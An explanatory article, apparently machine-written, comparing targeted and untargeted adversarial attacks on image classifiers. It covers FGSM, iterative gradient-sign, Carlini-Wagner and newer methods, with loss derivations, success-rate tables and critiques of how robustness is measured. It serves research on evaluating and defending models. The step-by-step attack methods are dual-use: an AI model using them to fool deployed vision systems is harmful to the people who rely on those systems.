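# Targeted and untargeted success of adversarial attacks: gradient-sign methods, optimisation and generators compared

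## Adversarial examples and how attack success is counted

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The most studied inputs are photographs. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early instances of such attacks to 1988, with work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks have the same weakness and coined the term "adversarial examples".

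An untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. For example, if the attacker wants a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, the attack fails if the model classifies it as a flowerpot.

Most attacks, targeted or untargeted, use a loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from a given label, and its gradient, the direction of pixel change that raises the loss fastest. A gradient-sign method changes every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, in one step or many. An optimisation-based attack solves a separate minimisation problem for each input that balances the size of the change against the attack's success. A generator is a neural network that the attacker trains once and then uses to produce a perturbation,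 or a whole adversarial image, in a single forward pass.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each of its K classes it computes a score, the logit, written z_1 to z_K. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

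The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest one. For example, a classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are then 94.65%, 4.71% and 0.64%, and the label is "cat". Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 0 keeps the label but raises the probability of "cat" to 99.75%. If the classifier doubled its logits on every image, its labels would stay the same and the same adversarial examples would fool it, but its confidence would be higher. Some attacks fail on confident models for purely numerical reasons.

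### How large a change is

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

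The three distances can rank the same changes very differently. Turning one pixel of a grey-scale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all of them. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 gives an L0 distance of 50,176, an L2 distance of about 24 and an L-infinity distance of about 0.06. The second change is therefore much larger than the first by L2, but only about a sixteenth as large by L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner do not consider any of the three a perfect measure of what people can see.

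Most of the experiments on transfer use L-infinity with a fixed perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set ε to 16/255 for the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so each value can change by up to 16 levels.

When the budget is fixed, researchers compare attacks by success rate. An optimisation-based attack can also run without a budget and search for the smallest change that works. Its success rate may then reach 100%, so researchers compare the size of the change instead. A success rate is almost meaningless if it is reported without either the budget or the size of the change.

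### The two goals, and what the attacker can reach

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, y for the correct label and t for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The two problems are then:

- Untargeted: find an image x' within distance ε of x such that C(x') ≠ y.
- Targeted: find an image x' within distance ε of x such that C(x') = t, where t ≠ y.

In both cases the values of x' must stay between 0 and 1. Every solution to the targeted problem also solves the untargeted one, so an attacker could in principle solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, version of this procedure. They call it strictly less powerful and leave it out of their study. NIST likewise uses the stronger goal, a change to whatever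 class the attacker chooses, in its general definition of adversarial examples, before it separates targeted from untargeted attacks. Saying that a model is "vulnerable to adversarial examples" therefore does not specify which goal the attacker reached.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For the methods compared here, the most important parts of that knowledge are the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

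A black-box attacker can still use gradients by building the adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then using it against the victim model. If the example works there too, it transfers. "Surrogate" and "victim" are the terms Wang and colleagues use. NIST calls the same pair the "substitute model" and "target model", but "target model" can be confused with the target label.

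NIST's terms may change. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft successor, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which builds on the earlier series and again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is taking comments until 18 December. It also uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of the 2025 edition's "AI".

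### How the two success rates are related

The untargeted success rate U is the share of attacked images with C(x') ≠ y, and the targeted success rate T is the share with C(x') = t. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) uses one formula for both, hits divided by samples, and changes only which labels count as a hit. Since t is always a wrong label, every image that counts towards T also counts towards U, so T cannot be higher than U on the same set of adversarial images.

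Suppose that out of 1,000 altered images, 300 receive the label the attacker chose, 450 receive some other wrong label, and 250 keep the correct one. Then the targeted success rate T is 30% and the untargeted success rate U is 75%. The 45-point difference is the share of images that received a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

Published figures often come from two sets of images, though, because researchers usually run a separate attack for each goal, with a different loss and sometimes different settings. Wang and colleagues, for instance, allow 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. T can therefore exceed U. A targeted search can find wrong labels that a direct untargeted search misses, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this in its test suite, AutoAttack.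 The suite measures whether a model resists any misclassification, but two of its four attacks are targeted, each aimed at nine classes in turn.

The number of iterations alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue that targeted transfer seemed so difficult largely because researchers usually stopped attacks after a few iterations, before they had converged.

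The choice of denominator can also make the targeted rate higher than the untargeted one. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports, alongside the ordinary rates, two transfer rates that count only examples that had already succeeded on the surrogate. The untargeted transfer rate includes all examples that fooled the surrogate, while the targeted rate includes only those that produced the chosen label there. If 900 of 1,000 examples fool the surrogate and 360 of those also fool the victim, the untargeted transfer rate is 40%. If only 100 of the 1,000 produce the chosen label on the surrogate and 60 of those also produce it on the victim, the targeted transfer rate is 60%. The targeted rate is higher even though only 60 examples met the targeted goal on both models, compared with 360 for the untargeted goal.

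### Choice of target, number of classes and clean error

A targeted success rate depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. In the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong class and report the easiest or the hardest one, respectively. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sample 100 targets instead to save time. Other experimenters target the least likely class, which tends to be hard to reach because it has the lowest probability on the unaltered image.

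How target classes are chosen and counted can matter more than the choice of attack. If an attack has an independent 10% chance of reaching each of nine wrong classes, its average-case success rate is 10%. In the best case, where reaching any of the nine is enough, it succeeds 61% of the time. In the worst case, where it must reach all nine, it practically never succeeds. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, so the true spread is narrower, but the best-case rate is still the highest and the worst-case rate the lowest. A best-case rate over all wrong classes is an untargeted rate, since reaching any wrong class counts as success. Some papers state which targets they use. For example, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) labels its main results as coming from a "random-target scenario".

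The targeted success rate expected by chance depends on the number of classes. If an attack only causes some misclassification, and the target is chosen at random from the K − 1 wrong classes, the image will be given the target label with probability 1/(K − 1). That is about 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 11% with ten. A targeted rate of 11% on a ten-class problem may therefore be due to chance. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a plain cross-entropy attack transferred from one standard ImageNet network to another reaches a targeted rate of 11.3%, about a hundred times the chance rate for 1,000 classes.

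The more possible targets there are, the more specific each one is. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, compares the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with the roughly 10^26 possible transcriptions of five English words. It hypothesises that the more precise the target, the less well an attack transfers, even when it still works on the model it was built on. Chance alone would predict some drop in transfer but not its size, and the image experiments show that steering towards a target can beat chance by a wide margin.

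Averages also hide large differences between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often adversarial versions of each starting image would transfer. The mean for targeted attacks was 0.02, and no image scored above 0.6.

Clean error, the share of unaltered images that the model already gets wrong, distorts the two rates very unequally. A classifier with a clean error of 20% gives an untargeted rate of 20% to an attacker who changes nothing. If an attack fools a share s of the images that the model had right, and leaves the others wrong, the measured rate is

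U = e + (1 − e) · s

where e is the clean error. With e at 20%, an attack that fools only a quarter of the correctly classified images scores 40%. High clean error is thus one candidate explanation for the nearly constant scores, around 40%, that Wang and colleagues report for most gradient-based attacks on a robustly trained model, meaning one trained on adversarial examples to resist them.

Including images that the model already mislabels barely raises the targeted success rate when targets are chosen at random. Such an image already has the target label with probability 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, so a clean error of 20% adds about 0.02 percentage points with 1,000 classes and about 2 with ten. The effect is larger in the best case, where the attack is scored on the easiest target for each image. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time,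 the easiest target requires no change for the other 20% of images.

To avoid counting the model's own mistakes as attack successes, an evaluation can exclude every image that the model misclassifies before the attack. Croce and Hein's definition does this by starting from a correctly classified point. In transfer experiments, the filter has to use the victim's predictions, since the victim may misclassify a clean image that the surrogate labels correctly.

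### The gradient of the loss for each goal

Counting aside, the two goals also differ in how hard the usual loss pushes. The cross-entropy loss for a class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. For a target t, substituting the softmax formula gives

−log p_t = −z_t + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The first term has derivative −1 with respect to z_t and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second term has derivative exp(z_i) divided by the sum, which is p_i, with respect to any logit z_i. The derivative of the loss is therefore −(1 − p_t) for the target's logit and p_i for each of the others. The untargeted loss, −log p_y, has the same form with y in place of t. A targeted attacker lowers −log p_t, and an untargeted attacker raises −log p_y.

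For the photograph of the cat, with "truck" as the target, the figures are:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.9465 | 0.0471 | 0.0064 |
| Derivative of the untargeted loss | −0.0535 | 0.0471 | 0.0064 |
| Derivative of the targeted loss | 0.9465 | 0.0471 | −0.9936 |

The gradient on the pixels is the sum of the logits' gradients, weighted by these derivatives. At the start, the targeted loss pushes "truck" up and "cat" down at nearly full strength. The untargeted push is almost twenty times weaker because the model is confident. It also raises "dog" about seven times as strongly as "truck", so an untargeted attack tends to move towards a class the model already ranked high, and seldom towards a randomly chosen label.

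The relative sizes of the two gradients reverse as the attacks succeed. The untargeted gradient grows towards full size as p_y falls, while the targeted gradient shrinks. At logits of 1, 2 and 9, the derivative for "truck" is only −0.0012. This shrinking hardly matters on a white-box model, since the label is already "truck". It may matter a good deal for transfer, where a larger logit lead for "truck" on the surrogate could help the example succeed on a different model.

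The effect of a small gradient depends on the attack method. A gradient-sign method ignores the gradient's magnitude, so a small gradient works as well as a large one until floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero. In an optimisation-based attack with a distance penalty, the penalty increasingly determines the update as the loss gradient shrinks. When training a generator, images that the model already assigns to the target class contribute little to the next weight update.

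Croce and Hein saw this rounding to zero when they ran 100 iterations of PGD, a many-step gradient-sign attack, with a budget of 0.031 on a defended CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of how easily it could be fooled. By the formula above, a targeted loss on the same model would have started with weights close to −1 and +1. A targeted run can therefore beat an untargeted one on the same model even when the targeted goal is no easier.

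The margin loss is the gap between the highest competing logit and the logit of the target class. Its derivatives on those two logits stay at +1 and −1, so they do not fade as the model becomes more confident. Croce and Hein compared the losses for untargeted attacks on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity changes. With cross-entropy, the standard version of PGD that most often did best failed to find an adversarial example for 54.84% of images on average. With the untargeted form of the margin loss, the failure rate was 50.42%. Changing only the loss raised untargeted success by more than four percentage points, with the same models, budgets and number of steps.

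## One gradient step against full optimisation

When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, a single gradient step gave all 1,000 test images a wrong label, with about the smallest change an image file can record. When they aimed for a randomly chosen label instead, the same method worked on only 2% of the images, however large a change they allowed. Their own optimisation-based attack succeeded on every image in both cases.

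These figures come from a white-box comparison that Carlini and Wagner released in 2016 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. They attacked Inception v3 and two small networks they had trained themselves, one on MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes) with 99.5% accuracy and one on CIFAR-10 with 80%. They used the first 1,000 test images for each small network, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly.

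### Gradient-sign methods

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. With loss(x, y) for the cross-entropy loss of image x and label y, and ∇ for its gradient with respect to the pixels, the two versions are:

- Untargeted: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y))
- Targeted: x' = x − ε · sign(∇ loss(x, t))

Here y is the correct label and t the chosen one, and every pixel value moves by exactly ε.

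*Ten years after ImageNet* explains the use of the sign with a linear model, whose output is w · x. If no input value may change by more than ε, the output changes most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then changes by ε · m · d, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of values. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values. In a linear model of that size with an average absolute weight of 0.01, a change of 0.004 per value would move the output by almost 11. On a neural network, this step is the best one only as far as the gradient stays the same along it.

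The iterative gradient sign method (I-FGSM, also called BIM) takes many steps of a smaller size α and recalculates the gradient before each one:

x_0 = x,  x_(i+1) = clip(x_i − α · sign(∇ loss(x_i, t)))

Clipping keeps every value within ε of its value in the original image. Carlini and Wagner give the starting point as 0, but the method only makes sense as a series of small FGSM steps if it starts from the image. PGD is a similar method that usually starts from a random point near the image.

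For each image and target, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which these methods produced the target label. They set α to 1/256 for the iterative method and recorded a failure only if no ε worked.

### Attacks that solve a minimisation problem

The attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 looks for the image closest to x that the model gives the label t. The condition on the label is hard for an optimiser to handle directly, so they replaced it with a loss:

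minimise c · ‖x − x'‖² + loss(x', t), with every value of x' between 0 and 1

The attack is named after L-BFGS, the general-purpose minimisation algorithm used to solve this problem. The constant c sets the weight of the distance relative to the loss. The attacker solves the problem for different values of c and keeps the closest image that the model classifies as the target.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack has the same plan, with a different loss and a different way of keeping the pixel values valid:

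minimise ‖x' − x‖² + c · f(x'), where x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x') = max(highest competing logit − target logit, −κ)

The function f is the margin loss with a floor at −κ. In the main comparison κ is 0, so f reaches its floor as soon as the target has the highest logit. After that, only the distance term affects the optimiser, which moves the image back towards the original. With a larger κ, f reaches its floor only when the target's logit exceeds the next highest by κ.

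The attack optimises w instead of the pixels. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel value, and the optimiser can run without clipping. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks, because it reached equally good solutions faster than plain gradient descent.

In this formula, c multiplies the loss, so a smaller c puts more weight on keeping the change small. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. For 70% of attacks, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could find, and for 98% it was within 30%.

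The attack must also still work after the finished image is saved, which rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. Rounding can undo changes this small, so the image was repaired where necessary by altering one pixel value at a time. An attack counted as a success only if it worked after rounding.

For their L-infinity attack, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds. They do not penalise the L-infinity distance itself because it depends only on the largest change. Its gradient does not reduce the second largest, so the optimiser can alternate between the two without making progress. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, and after each run they freeze the pixel whose change contributed least. They stop when the attack no longer succeeds.

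The comparison also includes two older attacks. DeepFool, an untargeted L2 attack, treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats this until the label changes. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (2023) adapts it to target a chosen class. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted L0 attack, changes two pixels at a time, choosing the pair that best combines a rise in the target class's logit with a fall in the others.

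### Success rates and sizes of change

The table gives the success rates of the three L-infinity attacks, with the average size of the successful changes in brackets. For ImageNet, the outer columns contain the results Carlini and Wagner label "untargeted" and "least likely".

| Attack | Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 100% (0.22) | 42% (0.26) | 0% |
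| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 99% (0.015) | 51% (0.029) | 1% (0.34) |
| FGSM | ImageNet | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | MNIST | 100% (0.14) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.26) |
| Iterative gradient sign | CIFAR-10 | 100% (0.0078) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.023) |
| Iterative gradient sign | ImageNet | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 100% (0.13) | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.23) |
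| Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 100% (0.0092) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.019) |
| Carlini-Wagner | ImageNet | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

On the two ten-class datasets, FGSM succeeds almost always on the easiest target and almost never on the hardest. Much of this spread comes from counting only the easiest or hardest of the nine wrong classes for each image. If FGSM had an independent 51% chance of reaching each wrong class, its success rates would be 99.8% and 0.2%, close to the 99% and 1% measured on CIFAR-10. The random-target column is therefore the fairest summary of what one step can do. FGSM reaches a given wrong class about half the time with ten classes and almost never with 1,000.

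Allowing larger changes would not have helped FGSM, since a success counted whatever the size of the change. Even on the 2% of ImageNet images where it succeeded, FGSM needed an average change of 0.064, or about 16 of the 256 pixel levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached random targets on all the images with an average change of 0.006. The true gap is probably wider, because FGSM's average excludes the 98% of images on which it failed.

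Iteration alone closes almost the whole gap in success rate between FGSM and full optimisation. Iterative gradient sign uses the same loss and sign rule as FGSM but reaches random targets on 99% to 100% of images. Full optimisation with the margin loss adds at most two percentage points. Its main benefit is that it changes the image less, and on ImageNet this benefit grows with the difficulty of the target. For a random class, the change is 0.006 with full optimisation and 0.01 with iterative gradient sign. For the least likely class, the figures are 0.01 and 0.03, so at a fixed budget between them the two attacks' success rates would probably differ a good deal.

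In one case on CIFAR-10, the easiest target, iterative gradient sign needed a smaller average change than the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.0078 against 0.0092). The difference is only about a third of one pixel level, but it contradicts the claim in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" that its attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset. The paper also states that on ImageNet, flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level, could produce any desired label. Its average changes for random and least likely targets were about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so this cannot have been true of every image and target.

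On ImageNet, the three methods differ only when the attack is targeted. In the column for untargeted attacks, all three have the same average change of 0.004. This is one level, the smallest change a saved image can contain, so the column can't show which attack is best.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an L2 distance of 0.17 for the easiest target, while DeepFool needed 0.85. On ImageNet the figures were 0.32 and 0.91. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changed an average of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 for a random target, against 58 for the better version of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0% without running it, because its search over pairs of pixels would have taken about 2^36 operations per step.

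### Why a single step misses the target

A classifier with one feature, x, and three classes is enough to show how a step can succeed at the untargeted goal and fail at the targeted one. Let the logits be

z_A = −x,  z_B = 0.5,  z_C = x

The label is A when x is below −0.5, B when it is between −0.5 and 0.5, and C when it is above 0.5. Suppose x starts at −0.6, in class A, and the attacker wants class B. Lowering the loss for B means raising x. One step of 1.5 takes x to 0.9, where the logits for A, B and C are −0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The label is now C, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

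If the attacker follows the same gradient rule in steps of 0.1, the second step takes x to −0.4, which is in class B. An attack that stops once it reaches the target label ends there. If it continues, on the sixth step x reaches 0, where B's probability is highest. The gradient changes sign beyond 0, so further steps take x back towards it. Even if the attack takes 15 steps, which add up to the same total distance of 1.5, x stays in class B once it has entered.

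Overshoot can explain failures at a fixed step size, but in this example any single step between 0.1 and 1.1 would land in class B. Carlini and Wagner searched over step sizes, and FGSM still failed on 98% of the ImageNet images, so many of its failures must have another cause.

With two features, u and v, a single step can miss at every size. Let the logits be

z_A = 4,  z_B = 3u + v,  z_C = u + 5v

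and let u and v both start at 0, in class A. The target is again B. Both features raise B's logit, and C has very little probability at the start, so the targeted FGSM step raises both features by ε. The logits of B and C become 4ε and 6ε. Once ε exceeds 2/3, the label changes to C, and it never becomes B.

An attack can still reach class B, for example by raising u alone to 1.4, which gives logits of 4, 4.2 and 1.4. FGSM misses it because the sign rule moves u and v equally far, although v raises B's logit only a third as much as u does and raises C's far more. Iterative gradient sign uses the same rule but recalculates the gradient after each step and lowers v whenever C becomes too probable. With steps of 0.1, it enters class B after 13 steps, at u = 1.3 and v = 0.3.

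An image has hundreds of thousands of values, and ImageNet has 998 classes that are neither the original nor the target, so a straight line from the image has many chances to enter a class other than the target. Entering any class but the original counts as an untargeted success, which fits FGSM's success rates on Inception v3 of 100% untargeted and 2% targeted. The rise in targeted success from 2% to 99% with many small steps also fits, since the iterative method differs from FGSM mainly in recalculating the gradient.

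### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

Before choosing the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f on 1,000 randomly chosen attacks. They ran 10,000 iterations of Adam for each of 20 values of c. The table gives the MNIST results for five of the losses, all with the tanh change of variables. The figures are average L2 changes, with success rates in brackets. In the loss formulas, p is a softmax probability.

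| Loss to minimise | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_t | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Highest competing p − p_t, floor at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 0.5 − p_t, floor at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Margin loss, floor at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Softplus of the margin | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

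In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with changes 25% to 29% larger than those of the margin loss. The losses built on raw probabilities failed on about half of the random targets and about four in five of the hardest ones. Their average changes look small for these targets only because the averages leave out the failures. These results do not support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven.

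The tanh change of variables made little difference. With the margin loss and a random target, the average change to the image was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 when the optimiser instead clipped the image after every step.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences between the losses to the constant c. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep later. On the flat part, the gradient is so small that the image moves only if c is very large. Once the image has moved, the gradient grows quickly, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance, so the optimiser takes whichever path lowers the loss fastest. They measured an average gradient of 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example.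 For the loss 0.5 − p_t, the average c was about a million.

Carlini and Wagner give this argument for 0.5 − p_t and write that it is similar for cross-entropy, but it isn't, because the derivatives with respect to the target's logit differ. The derivative of p_t is p_t(1 − p_t), while that of −log p_t is −(1 − p_t), without the small factor p_t. If the target's probability is one in a million, the first is about 0.000001 and the second is almost exactly −1. They measured a gradient of 2^−20, or about one in a million, as one would expect of a raw probability. Their explanation therefore fits the losses that often failed in the table, but not cross-entropy. The slides of their conference talk also use a raw-probability loss, 1 − p_t, to introduce the method.

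The softplus loss provides a second check. Cross-entropy can be written as

−log p_t = log(1 + the sum of exp(z_i − z_t) over all competing classes i)

Softplus of the margin is cross-entropy with only the largest term of the sum kept, and the constant that Carlini and Wagner subtract from it doesn't affect the gradient. In the earlier example of a cat photograph with "truck" as the target, cross-entropy is 5.06 and softplus is 5.01. Yet on MNIST, the average change for random targets was 3.53 with the softplus loss, nearly as small as with the margin loss, and 4.35 with cross-entropy. The general shape of cross-entropy therefore can't account for the extra 25% either.

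One remaining difference is that cross-entropy pushes down all the competing classes, even those that aren't preventing the target from being predicted, which may require some extra change. A numerical problem in the code is also possible. The printed formula for cross-entropy has the wrong sign, so it doesn't show what the experiment computed.

Numerical problems stopped the L-BFGS attack with cross-entropy from making progress on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes a classifier extremely confident. Distillation increased the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, so many probabilities and gradients rounded to zero. The attack worked again when Carlini and Wagner switched to a loss based on logits or divided the logits by a constant. A targeted cross-entropy loss should have this problem only if the software rounds the probability to zero before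 it takes the logarithm.

Dividing the logits did not rescue FGSM, and the authors could not explain why. All three of their own attacks succeeded on every image.

### Whether the ordering holds in later tests

Later tests support the advantage of many steps over one when the attacks are well implemented, but they do not consistently show that the Carlini-Wagner attack outperforms the iterative gradient-sign method.

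In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on the untargeted goal, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality score is 100% if an attack always matches the smallest change found by any attack in the test. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity distance, the best implementation of iterative gradient sign scored 94.6%, FGSM 62.9% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.5%.

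The limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because it normally runs thousands of steps for each value of c, and Cinà and colleagues had to fit both the search for c and all the steps into that limit. Its low score shows that it is inefficient at 2,000 passes, but is weak evidence of how well it would do with more time. The best attack on CIFAR-10 was a targeted one from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, so a targeted search again helped with the untargeted goal.

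The ranking of the attacks varies much more in two smaller studies. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack against five small networks on three datasets and measured the drop in accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack caused the smallest drop in 6 of the 15 network-dataset combinations, and FGSM caused a larger drop than PGD in 6. On MNIST, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a simple fully connected network by 68 percentage points, while PGD reduced it by 33.

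Podder and Ghosh, in the 2024 conference paper *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that accuracy, apparently on MNIST, fell to 10% under FGSM and 1.35% under PGD but was still 97.7% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner images were also more distorted than the FGSM images. The settings or the code are the likely cause, because an attack designed to find the smallest successful change should not produce large changes that fail.

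Both studies used the same software, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues found that the choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. One many-step attack with L1 distance on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with the Toolbox version, which restarts the attack five times by default and so uses up its passes sooner. Rankings from a single library with default settings are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

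None of these tests repeats Carlini and Wagner's targeted comparison, where the methods differed most. Some researchers now assume that one-step targeted attacks are weak. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), a study of systems that build a map while tracking their own position, omits FGSM from its targeted experiments on the grounds that a single gradient step is too weak.

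### Newer targeted attacks

Recent optimisation-based attacks try to use fewer steps by choosing each one better. In *JMA*, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise the Carlini-Wagner attack for handling only two logits at a time, the target's and its strongest competitor's. A step that lowers one competitor may raise another, which the attack must later correct. Their attack approximates the network as linear and calculates which combination of outputs would produce the desired label with the smallest change to the image. On ordinary classifiers, they report results comparable to those of the best existing attacks in much less computing time. The gains are larger for classifiers that give an image several labels at once, where the attack could change up to 10 of 20 labels as desired.

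*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, which has a more demanding goal. The attacker chooses an ordered list of K classes, and the model has to rank them in that order above all other classes. With K = 1, this is the ordinary targeted attack. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) had earlier extended the Carlini-Wagner attack to such lists.

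Each iteration of RisingAttacK has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradients of the relevant logits with respect to the pixels, and use them to approximate the logits as linear functions of the image.
2. Write the desired ranking as a set of linear inequalities, such as "the first target's logit must exceed the second's by a given margin".
3. Find the smallest L2 change that satisfies all the inequalities.
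4. Apply the change, after trimming the most extreme 0.5% of its values.

The third step would normally be very slow for an image with about 150,000 values. The attack speeds it up by searching only the changes that affect the inequalities, which are all combinations of a small number of basic patterns. It finds these patterns with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions, and then only chooses how much of each to use. It first measures the change from the current image, to reach the desired ranking quickly, and later from the original image, to make the total change smaller.

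Paniagua and colleagues compared RisingAttacK with an earlier method for the same goal, QuadAttacK, from *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023). QuadAttacK solves a similar problem for the network's internal features and then looks for an image that produces those features. The table shows averages for random targets on ImageNet with 60 iterations, with QuadAttacK's figure first in each cell.

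| Network | Success, K = 1 | L2 change, K = 1 | Success, K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.96% / 99.92% | 1.44 / 0.61 | 60.2% / 84.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% / 100% | 1.52 / 0.70 | 17.3% / 93.7% |
| ViT-B | 99.98% / 93.88% | 1.57 / 0.44 | 68.7% / 99.4% |
| DeiT-B | 100% / 97.94% | 1.39 / 0.33 | 86.4% / 98.5% |

For the ordinary targeted attack, RisingAttacK more than halved the L2 change on every network, but it succeeded slightly less often on the two transformer networks, ViT-B and DeiT-B. Its advantage in success rate appears with long lists of targets. The RisingAttacK paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms QuadAttacK relies on a score that combines success with the size of the change. With five targets on ViT-B, RisingAttacK's score is better by a factor of 1.76, although its success rate was 57.1% and QuadAttacK's was 99.8%. The average change covers only successful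 attacks, so in a case like this the two methods' averages come from different sets of images.

Paniagua and colleagues also targeted the classes that each model ranked lowest for the image, and found them no harder to reach than random ones. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier experiment on Inception v3, the least likely class needed an L2 change of 2.22, compared with 0.96 for a random class. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, so a low initial probability may not by itself make a target hard to reach.

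## Targeted attacks as a test of robustly trained models

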